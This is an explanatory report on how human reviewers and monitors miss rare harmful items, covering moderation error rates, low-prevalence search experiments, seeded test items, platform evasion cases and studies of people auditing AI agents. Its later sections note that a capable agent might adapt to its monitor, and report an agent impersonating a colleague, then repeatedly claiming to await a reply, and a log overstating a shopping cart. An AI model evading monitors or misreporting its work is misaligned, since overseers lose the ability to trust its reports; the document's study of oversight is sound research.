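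An average can hide poor performance on hard cases, just as it can in small languages. Most posts in a review queue are easy, so a model that handles them more consistently than a hurried moderator can score better overall even if it does badly on satire or reclaimed slurs. Employees who deal with escalated cases see mainly the hard ones.

The two sides may also define mistakes differently. Suppose moderators have often removed satirical posts that the rules allow. A model trained on their decisions will learn to remove satire too. Testers will count these removals as successes if they treat another moderator's verdict as the correct answer, but as errors if policy specialists label the test posts. Moderators' labels can also understate the model's accuracy, because a correct decision counts as an error when the moderator who labelled the post was wrong. Meta's reply to the Guardian did not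 include the underlying error rates or the source of the correct answers.

The claimed gains are moderate in any case. If reviewers are wrong one time in ten, models that make 13% fewer mistakes are wrong about one time in 11 or 12. In the earlier example of an AI agent, finding 10% more violations would raise the hit rate from 70% to 77%, and the share of harm caught from 56% to about 62%. That would be useful, but auditors would still miss more than a third of the harmful actions. Wrongful removals can also increase while the error rate falls, if cheap review leads a platform to judge many more posts.

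Public complaints, like appeals, reveal wrongful removals better than misses. They provide a partial check on the claim of 13% fewer mistakes, but little check on the claim of 10% more violations found. To test the second claim, specialists would have to label a random sample of posts without knowing the model's decisions. The same gap would exist with AI agents. A user whose agent stops halfway through a harmless task will report it, but a harmful action that an AI reviewer approved may go unnoticed.

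## Experiments on finding rare targets

Platforms rarely know how much harm their reviewers miss, because nobody has the right answer for every post. In experiments, psychologists can count misses exactly because they place the targets themselves. Most of these experiments ask people to search images, partly because radiologists and airport screeners do this for a living and their targets are rare.

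People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and this low-prevalence effect can be large. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reviewers see only the queue, so the relevant rate for them is its precision, which was 4.5% in the Twitter example and 0.8% in the agent example.

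### Failing to see a target and declining to report it

A reviewer can miss a harmful item because it looks much like a harmless one, or because the reviewer wants more evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes every item gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Suppose this level averages 0 for harmless items and 2 for harmful ones, and varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, d′, which here is 2. The reviewer reports an item if suspicion passes a threshold, and the *criterion*, c, is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the two averages.

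Researchers can calculate both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless items that the reviewer reports:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The next table applies the model to an invented queue of 2,000 items, 90 of them harmful, which matches the 4.5% precision in the Twitter example. Sensitivity is 2 in every row.

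| Suspicion needed to report an item | Harmful items caught | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 14 | 303 | 317 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 45 | 43 | 88 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 62 | 12 | 74 |

The reviewer in the last row makes the fewest errors but lets through more than two thirds of the harm. An employer who rewards only accuracy therefore encourages reviewers to miss rare targets. The first row is the best of the three only if one miss is at least as bad as about 8.4 false alarms.

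*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect compared searches in which 1–30% of the displays contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (g = −1.80, 95% interval −2.14 to −1.46, where g is the difference in standard deviations). Their sensitivity did not reliably change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

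The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. This can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. They also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people come to expect that answer.

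### Cancers slipped into normal work

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast screening under fictitious names. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each case was read by just one of them. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where 50% of the cases had cancer.

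The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible to an expert who expected to find some.

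By the formulas above, the criterion moved towards "absent" in the clinic, and sensitivity fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. These values are rough because they pool different readers. They suggest that a rare target can be harder to find as well as less likely to be reported, although the meta-analysis found no drop in sensitivity on average.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it probably doesn't explain why they missed fewer cancers there. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with cancer in only 1% of cases would require thousands of healthy ones. With only 50 cancers, the 30% figure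 is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

### Attention and the unexpected

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep paying attention over a long period. Early vigilance experiments used brief signals, so an observer who was distracted for a moment could miss one and not get another look. Mammograms, posts and agents' logs stay on the screen until the reader moves on, yet people still miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem, and the evidence on it from moderation was mixed.

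People differ a great deal in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a letter T among similar shapes and take short tests of vigilance, visual memory and control of attention. Scores on each test correlated weakly with success at finding rare targets, at about 0.3. Success when half the displays had a target was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. A developer could therefore try out prospective auditors on a batch with many harmful actions, which would take far less time than a test at realistic rates. The experiment used letters, so it did not test whether this works for agent logs.

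Eye tracking helps explain how people miss things. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes three kinds of error in radiology, traditionally thought to be about equally common. The radiologist's eyes may never land on the target, may pass over it too quickly, or may rest on it for some time before the radiologist decides it is harmless. An auditor could similarly skip a line of a log, skim it, or read it carefully and misjudge it. Telling auditors to report weaker evidence would mainly help with the third kind of error.

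People also overlook things they are not looking for. In an experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small white nodules, and only four reported a gorilla picture that researchers had inserted. Finding one target can make people more likely to miss another in the same image. Auditors should therefore look for harms beyond those on a checklist, and keep reading a log after they find one harmful action.

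### Seeded test items

Most attempts to weaken the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted when researchers showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, and when researchers made people wait before answering. Filming participants improved their overall performance but did not reduce the effect. The effect disappeared when people had to pick the item in each image that most resembled the target, but this method selects an item even when no target is present. When people then had to decide whether the item was a real target, the effect returned.

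Making targets seem more common works better. One way is to add *seeded test items*, known targets placed in the queue. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. Each completed 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a target, and another 250 ordinary trials with 50 extra trials added. The students learned the right answer after each extra trial. For about half of the students, the extra trials came in a single block, and half of those trials contained a target. For the others, the extra trials were scattered among the ordinary ones, and all of them contained a target.

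Both versions helped students find moderately more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed close to 2% or lower. In a later experiment with 81 students and two possible targets, T and O, the hit rate for the letter that made up most of the seeded items rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another experiment seeded only one of the two letters for some of its 160 participants. These participants became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at the shapes that resembled the letter seeded most often. They did not inspect more shapes when there were seeded items. A developer who seeds an audit queue with deleted files may therefore make auditors better at noticing deletions without helping them notice leaked data. Becker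 and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of examples, such as guns, knives and bombs, would help people find weapons in general.

Seeding also takes up part of the audit budget. In the first experiment, the scattered extra trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. In the agent example, the queue has 10,000 places and a precision of 0.8%, so the developer would have to give about 2,400 places to seeded items to reach 25%.

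Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar method on DiagnosUs, a working platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants labelled images of blood cells that might be cancerous. Among the images that needed labels, 20% showed a cancerous cell. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and people received feedback only on those. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the known images between 20% and 50%.

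When 20% of the feedback items contained a cancerous cell, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. More targets among the feedback items thus made people more willing to report one. This fits the meta-analysis, in which feedback at the natural rate made people more reluctant to report targets. The effect also creates a problem for measurement, because seeing many seeded targets changes how reviewers behave. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of known items with targets at the natural rate to measure performance, and another with more targets to train people.

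### Threat images at airports

Airports have long used seeded items. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was artificial. Many countries require this practice. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

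The results of threat image projection depend on how realistic the images are. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

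Screeners at that airport found 88% of the projected threats. This probably overstates how well they would find real ones, since some projected threats are recognizably fake. Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere, but that figure comes from a different test. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that detection improved at airports that adopted projection, but much of the performance data is classified.

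Seeded agent actions could have the same flaw. If an agent is formatting a spreadsheet and tries to copy a password file, an auditor may recognise the test without having learned to spot a harmful action that fits the task. Even with realistic items, the measured catch rate is imprecise. If auditors catch 70 of 100 seeded actions, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

### Second readers

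In the United Kingdom and most other European countries, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second reader helps find rare targets. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* that it does, but in an earlier experiment by other researchers, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

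If rarity makes everyone reluctant to report a target, more readers can even make matters worse. When three people vote and each has a hit rate of p, independently of the others, the majority finds a target with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If three auditors each have an independent 70% chance of catching a target, a majority of them will catch it 78% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, a majority will catch it only 35% of the time. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority of seven students missed more. An auditing team could instead act whenever any one auditor raises an alarm. This would catch at least as much as a single auditor would, but every extra auditor would add false alarms.

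Asking people how likely a target is can preserve information that a vote throws away. On DiagnosUs, Epping and colleagues adjusted the estimates with the formula

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta,$$

where p is the original estimate and f(p) the adjusted one. They used the images with known answers to find the values of α and β that best matched the truth. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an estimate of 35% becomes 59%, so an image that would have counted as healthy now counts as cancerous.

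The researchers adjusted each person's estimates, averaged nine of them for each image, and then adjusted the averages. In the group whose known images were 20% cancerous, this reduced misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for a vote, and false alarms were about 3%. Adjusting only the individual estimates raised each person's misses to about 60%. The averages need correction because nine cautious people produce a cautious average, and correcting them requires enough known items to estimate how cautious the people are.

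Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared double reading with seeding at the same workload. In double reading, two people searched each image. In seeding, one person searched each image and spent the saved time on added images with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets with seeding but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

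Each experiment was small, with seven pairs of initial readers. The advice drawn from them also may not suit agent audits. If missing a harmful action is far worse than investigating a harmless one, a developer may want auditors who report more harmful actions even if they also report more harmless ones.

### Computer prompts

A monitor could also show auditors which part of a log looked suspicious. Radiologists have used similar software for years. Experiments such as those in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) found that its prompts help people find the cancers it marks but make them more likely to miss unmarked cancers than if they had no software.

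Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether a written message beside the image would avoid this. Across four experiments, 152 students each looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The computer flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images. In two experiments only flagged images had a message, and in the other two every image had one, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent".

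Overall, students missed more of the cancers that the computer had failed to flag than of those it had flagged. The gap was larger when every image had a message. Students missed the fewest cancers in total when the computer said "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the rest. One of the four experiments showed the opposite pattern for misses, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. None of the experiments had a group that worked without the computer.

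Like the message "Cancer Absent", a low score from the monitor could lead an auditor to overlook harm. This would do the most damage in a random sample, which is meant to find what the monitor missed, so auditors should label the sample without seeing the scores. In a ranked queue, a highlighted line could draw attention away from a harmful line further down.

### When people widen the category

Rarity can also make people report too much. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, as threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

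In one of the experiments, participants acted as an ethics board and judged written proposals for scientific studies. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that as unethical proposals became rarer, participants started to reject innocuous ones.

Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare and they received feedback. Without feedback the effect disappeared, and there was a slight reversal that could be chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that rarity made both novices and experts more reluctant to report targets when they received feedback, but made no significant difference when they didn't. So the widening is clearest when people sort ambiguous items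 one at a time, and does not reliably occur when they search an image.

Reviewers seldom get immediate feedback on real cases. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, points out that if someone already knew the right answer, the screener would not be needed.

Of the tasks in the experiments, judging research proposals is the most like judging posts. A content reviewer reads a short text, decides whether it fits a vaguely defined category such as hate, and usually doesn't learn whether the decision was right. If a platform removes the worst posts automatically, its reviewers may gradually start to treat milder ones as violations. Clear written examples might limit this, although warnings did not help in the experiments.

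Auditing an agent involves both search and classification. Finding one harmful command in a long log is a search, and an auditor may give up too early. Deciding whether the command went beyond the user's instructions is a classification, and auditors could come to count more kinds of commands as violations. Missed harm is probably the greater danger, because auditors will know that harmful actions are rare. The radiologists knew that cancer was rare, and they missed 30% of the cancers even though clinical readers get no immediate feedback.

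### From images to text and code

Almost all these experiments used images, so their findings apply to posts and logs only by inference. People do miss errors in text too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. But that result alone does not show whether the doctors would have caught more if errors had been common.

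The experiments also covered a limited range of target rates. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of displays, and none had them in less than 1%. The Twitter queue, at 4.5%, is within that range, but the agent queue, at 0.8%, is slightly below what most researchers have tested.

If the effect does carry over, a better monitor would also help auditors catch a larger share of the harmful actions they review. Suppose it placed the same 80 harmful actions among the top 800 instead of the top 10,000, raising precision from 0.8% to 10%. In the early search experiment, people found 70% of targets when targets appeared 1% of the time and 84% when they appeared 10% of the time. At those hit rates, auditors would catch 67 harmful actions instead of 56, with less than a tenth as many reviews. The gain would be smaller if the better monitor also flagged harm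 that auditors find harder to recognise.

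## Deliberate evasion recorded by platforms

Unlike the targets in these experiments, banned posts on platforms often change in response to the people searching for them, because someone who wants a post to stay up can alter it and try again. Platforms, journalists and outside bodies have described several such cases in enough detail to show how review systems coped.

### Altered copies of the Christchurch video

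In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* explains why Facebook's software missed it. A classifier needs thousands of training examples, and such attacks are rare. A more sensitive classifier might flag thousands of live-streamed video games, and reviewers could then miss a real attack among them.

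Once Facebook had the video, it created a *hash*, a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies. Its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, but about 300,000 appeared on the site before Facebook removed them. The software stopped roughly 80% of the copies Facebook found that day, but the true share may have been lower because the count leaves out any copies that nobody found. Facebook eventually removed a total of 4.5 million posts and other items related to the attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

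Many copies got through because they no longer looked like the original. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. A core group kept uploading copies they had edited to defeat detection, but many other people changed the video without meaning to, for example by filming a television screen. Facebook's figures don't separate the two groups, so they don't show how many of the 300,000 copies were deliberate evasions.

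Facebook responded with a new detector that matched the soundtrack, which was often the same even when the picture had changed. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reported that Facebook also shared the versions it had found with other companies through an industry database. The main harm was to legitimate users, because Facebook banned every copy, including excerpts in news reports and clips that people shared to raise awareness. The company therefore didn't have to judge why each person had posted the video, but it also removed posts that condemned the attack.

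The number of copies alone would have made manual review difficult. Attempted uploads to YouTube peaked at one per second, according to The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019). Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in one day, an average of about 17 per second. To check every copy by hand, each of its roughly 15,000 reviewers would have had to review 100. At the 2021 pace of 130 reviews a day, that would have taken all of them about three quarters of a day, on top of reviewing everything else on the site.

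Matching saves time because one human verdict applies to every copy the software recognises. Facebook also sped up its review of urgent reports, but for videos whose broadcast had just ended, it did this only for reports of suicide. Users reported the Christchurch video for other reasons, so Facebook handled it under different procedures. Rosen said the company was considering speeding up review for more categories. That would help with similar attacks, but each added category would also give the same reviewers more urgent reports to handle.

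### Recall that goes out of date

A platform can only measure recall on harmful posts that someone has already recognised. Suppose a monitor places 80 of 100 harmful posts in the review queue. The authors of 50 posts then switch to a new form, which the monitor ranks highly enough only 10% of the time. The queue now receives 40 of the unchanged posts and 5 of the altered ones, so recall has fallen from 80% to 45%. (The numbers are invented.)

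The platform could easily overlook this drop. If it tests the monitor on last month's posts, recall will still be 80%. Its reviewers will also find 45 harmful posts instead of 80, so harm will appear to have fallen by almost half.

Scams on Facebook and Instagram show how a real measure can mislead. Scammers had used AI-generated videos of celebrities to promote fake investments. Meta says in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that its detection helped to cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. Over the same period, scammers increasingly posed as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check. The fall in reports about celebrities does not measure how many scams switched to other identities.

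Fresh labels can update a recall estimate, but reviewers first have to find examples of the new form, which leaves them less time for the ranked queue. A capable AI agent might also adapt to its monitor, so developers should not assume that recall measured before an agent's release will last.

### Racist emojis with low scores

After England lost the final of the men's European football championship in July 2021, Instagram users sent racist abuse to three of its Black players, Marcus Rashford, Jadon Sancho and Bukayo Saka. Some comments used monkey emojis, which are harmless in most other posts. According to BBC News' *Instagram admits moderation mistake over racist comments*, the BBC reported a comment with several orangutan emojis and within minutes got an automatic reply saying that the comment probably didn't break the rules.

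Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted that the software for prioritising reports had wrongly marked such comments as benign instead of sending them to human reviewers. User reports are supposed to reach reviewers when the monitor misses something, but here a second automated filter stopped them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate told the BBC that 88 (84%) of the 105 abusive accounts it had identified were still up. The group's *Euro ’21 Final, racism and Instagram* gives the share as 94%, perhaps because the group checked at a different time. Instagram had also had a warning in April, when Liverpool Football Club complained about monkey emojis sent to its players.

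According to Avadhanula and colleagues, Meta could not retrain its existing models quickly enough, so it wrote a detector that flagged posts that contained the emojis and discussed football, and used the tone of the text to estimate how likely each post was to be abusive. Reviewers then checked some of the flagged posts so that Meta's ranking system could learn how much weight to give the detector. Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta became substantially faster at removing new kinds of violation, but give no figures.

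This exploration uses up reviews, some of them on harmless posts. The detector was also deliberately narrow, because the link to football distinguished abuse from ordinary uses of the emojis. If the company built a separate detector for every new form of abuse, it would have to maintain a growing number of them.

Four years later, Meta still missed similar posts. The Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, ruled on two posts from May 2025 in *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). One was a Brazilian video that compared young footballers to monkeys, and the other was a comment under a video condemning a racist incident in Ireland. Twelve people reported the first and 62 reported the second.

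Meta's classifier judged the Brazilian post harmless. The Irish comment was in English, but the classifier could not confidently identify the language and took no action. Meta did not prioritize the users' reports for human review. When users appealed, reviewers looked at the post and the comment and left both up. Meta removed them in July, after the Oversight Board took up the cases.

Better ranking alone would therefore not have been enough. Meta blamed the reviewers' mistakes on ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance and problems with its tools. It also found that the Brazilian post had first gone to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

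The Oversight Board asked Meta to audit its training data and keep adding new hateful uses of emojis. According to Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, the company generally refreshes this data every day and includes posts that users report. But Meta's classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, and reviewers had approved both posts. If those decisions entered the training data, the new labels would have trained the classifier to repeat the mistake.

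Oxford researchers had annotators write a harmless counterpart to every hateful example by changing either the emoji or the words, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI's coming home*. A model trained on such pairs has to learn how the emoji and the text work together. The method takes more labour than collecting past decisions, and annotators can only write examples of abuse they already know about.

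Meta could also send more posts with these emojis to reviewers, or remove more of them automatically. But when the Oversight Board examined popular posts with the monkey emoji, most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. Some people also used the emoji to discuss racism they had encountered. Meta said its classifiers prioritize explicit violations because it wants to avoid wrongful removals. As a result, more coded abuse scores too low for Meta to act on, and only a random sample of posts would show how much.

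Since January 2025, Meta has generally removed hateful posts only after a user or a partner organisation reports them. This avoids many automated mistakes but makes Meta depend on reports, and 74 reports were not enough in these two cases. Reports also take time to sort. Twitter, for example, found a violation in fewer than 1% of Australian users' reports of hate.

Meta said that for events such as the World Cup, it might search for hateful comments before users report them. Owono (2026), a member of the board, welcomed this in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins*, but argued that Meta still does too little for people targeted by abusive posts that don't name them.

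Even a search limited to one tournament takes a lot of human work. FIFA, football's world governing body, scanned more than 6 million posts and comments during the group stage of the 2026 World Cup and referred 225,000 to reviewers (FIFA, 2026). That is about 13,000 a day, which would take roughly 100 people working at the pace of Meta's reviewers in 2021. About 40% of the referred items were abusive, a much higher share than in the Twitter example.

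### What people learn from a removal

People can see whether a platform has blocked their post or account, and they can use this in their next attempt. The group that edited the Christchurch video could tell at once which uploads had failed. In Taiwan, scammers who imitated well-known parcel-delivery brands registered new web addresses as quickly as Meta blocked the old ones. Meta began to look for suspicious addresses at registration, before they appeared on its platforms, and blocked more than 10,000.

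Coordinated campaigns can adapt on a larger scale. Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, relied on volume for years. Meta says its software usually blocked the campaign's advertisements before anyone saw them. In late January 2026, the activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods but now targeted Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta says it detected the activity and removed the accounts before the vote.

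The organisations behind Doppelganger had also started smaller campaigns that used different methods. One had only 21 accounts and pages on Facebook and Instagram. Smaller and more varied campaigns reach fewer people, but they give a defender fewer examples to build a detector from.

Meta responds to such campaigns by acting on accounts instead of individual posts. It removes whole networks at once to make it harder for them to return, according to Meta's *Security*. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* adds that the company keeps looking for new accounts connected to networks it has removed. This work needs investigators as well as reviewers, and investigators may have to leave known accounts active for longer to map a whole network. Meta acknowledges that these removals usually displace a threat and rarely eliminate it.

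Sometimes a platform has no posts to judge. In 2026, Meta disabled more than 575,000 accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. Nearly all were inactive, so classifiers that rely on behaviour had almost nothing to score. Meta found the accounts through other signals, including their registration details and computer-generated names that a Hindi speaker would be unlikely to choose. It believes someone was storing them for later scams. Acting this early can prevent harm, but the platform has to rely on a prediction, and a real person would lose an account if that prediction were wrong.

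User reports are also a weak way to detect scams. Another network had more than 500,000 accounts and pages, and its first posts looked like ordinary junk, so many users had no reason to report them. People who give money to a fake charity may never find out it was fake.

Platforms can make adaptation harder by disclosing less about how they detect violations. Halevy and colleagues say that some methods must stay confidential so that people can't exploit them, but that this makes it harder to work with academics. Secrecy also limits public scrutiny. Meta plans to share details of its emoji training data with the Oversight Board in confidence, so outsiders won't be able to check whether the daily updates work well. Users also find it harder to appeal if they don't know what a platform objected to, and Meta estimates that about one in ten of its removals is a mistake.

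Secrecy can also hinder other defenders. Meta publishes technical traces of the influence campaigns it removes so that other companies can find the same operators, but the operators can read them too.

### Why the cases give no rate of evasion

These cases show that people adapt to moderation, and they give some idea of how fast platforms respond. Instagram acknowledged its error within days of the 2021 final, when the abuse was national news. The two posts from May 2025 stayed up for about two months. But undetected evasion leaves no record, so the cases cannot show what share of harmful posts gets through or what share of evasion attempts succeeds.

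The same gap weakens claims that a defence is working. Meta concludes that behaviour-based detection remains effective against influence campaigns that use AI, noting that every network in its report used AI in some form and that it found them through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. This is good evidence that the approach catches some such campaigns, but a campaign that left none of those signals would not be in the report, however large it was.

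A rise in recorded abuse is just as hard to interpret. FIFA found 89,000 abusive posts and comments in the 2026 group stage, 13 times as many as in 2022, though it scanned only a third more. The share it identified as abusive rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.15% to 1.5%. The tournament had grown from 32 to 48 teams, and FIFA says better detection explains part of the increase. Without random samples from both tournaments, labelled to the same standard, nobody can tell how much of the rise is new abuse and how much is abuse the 2022 system missed.

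## Experiments with people who oversee AI agents

Most of the experiments on rare targets used images. Other researchers have tested how well people find faults in an AI agent's code, logs and written answers.

### How an agent's run differs from a post

A moderator can read most posts in seconds, but an agent's *run*, the full sequence of steps it takes on a task, may contain hundreds of steps that each look harmless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

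An auditor who saw only the message would find an ordinary question. To understand what went wrong, the auditor would have to connect the renamed account, the wrong recipient and the long wait.

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. An auditor could therefore have caught many of these errors, but only by reading steps well before the visible failure. A language model annotated the runs and nobody has repeated the annotation by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

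Reading the record may not be enough either, because some faults show up only when someone runs the agent's code or looks at the system it changed.

### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short programming tasks to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could inspect, test and change it before handing it in. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that was noted in a comment and made an automatic check fail. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a written requirement but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

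Participants readily identified the fault when the check failed, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. They handed in 43 defective solutions and rated their confidence in 34 of them at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Seeing their results before the second round did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

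Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it.

Most participants also did some checking of their own, but it was often unrelated to the defect. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

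| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which brings the total to 28.)

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. The participant had to think of that test or notice the error in the code. Some people produced evidence of a defect and then misread it.

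A developer who judged auditors by the number of tests they ran or messages they sent would therefore learn little about their hit rate. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it would be a serious problem in an audit queue, where almost every item is harmless.

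The low-prevalence effect could reduce the hit rate further where silent defects are rarer than in this experiment, in which a third of the tasks had them. But participants improved, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Some had become suspicious after seeing their results, and one reported starting to expect a trap. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%.

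### Better displays and false confidence

A clearer record of an agent's work might help people check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside summaries and screenshots.

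In the initial study, participants found these lists long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

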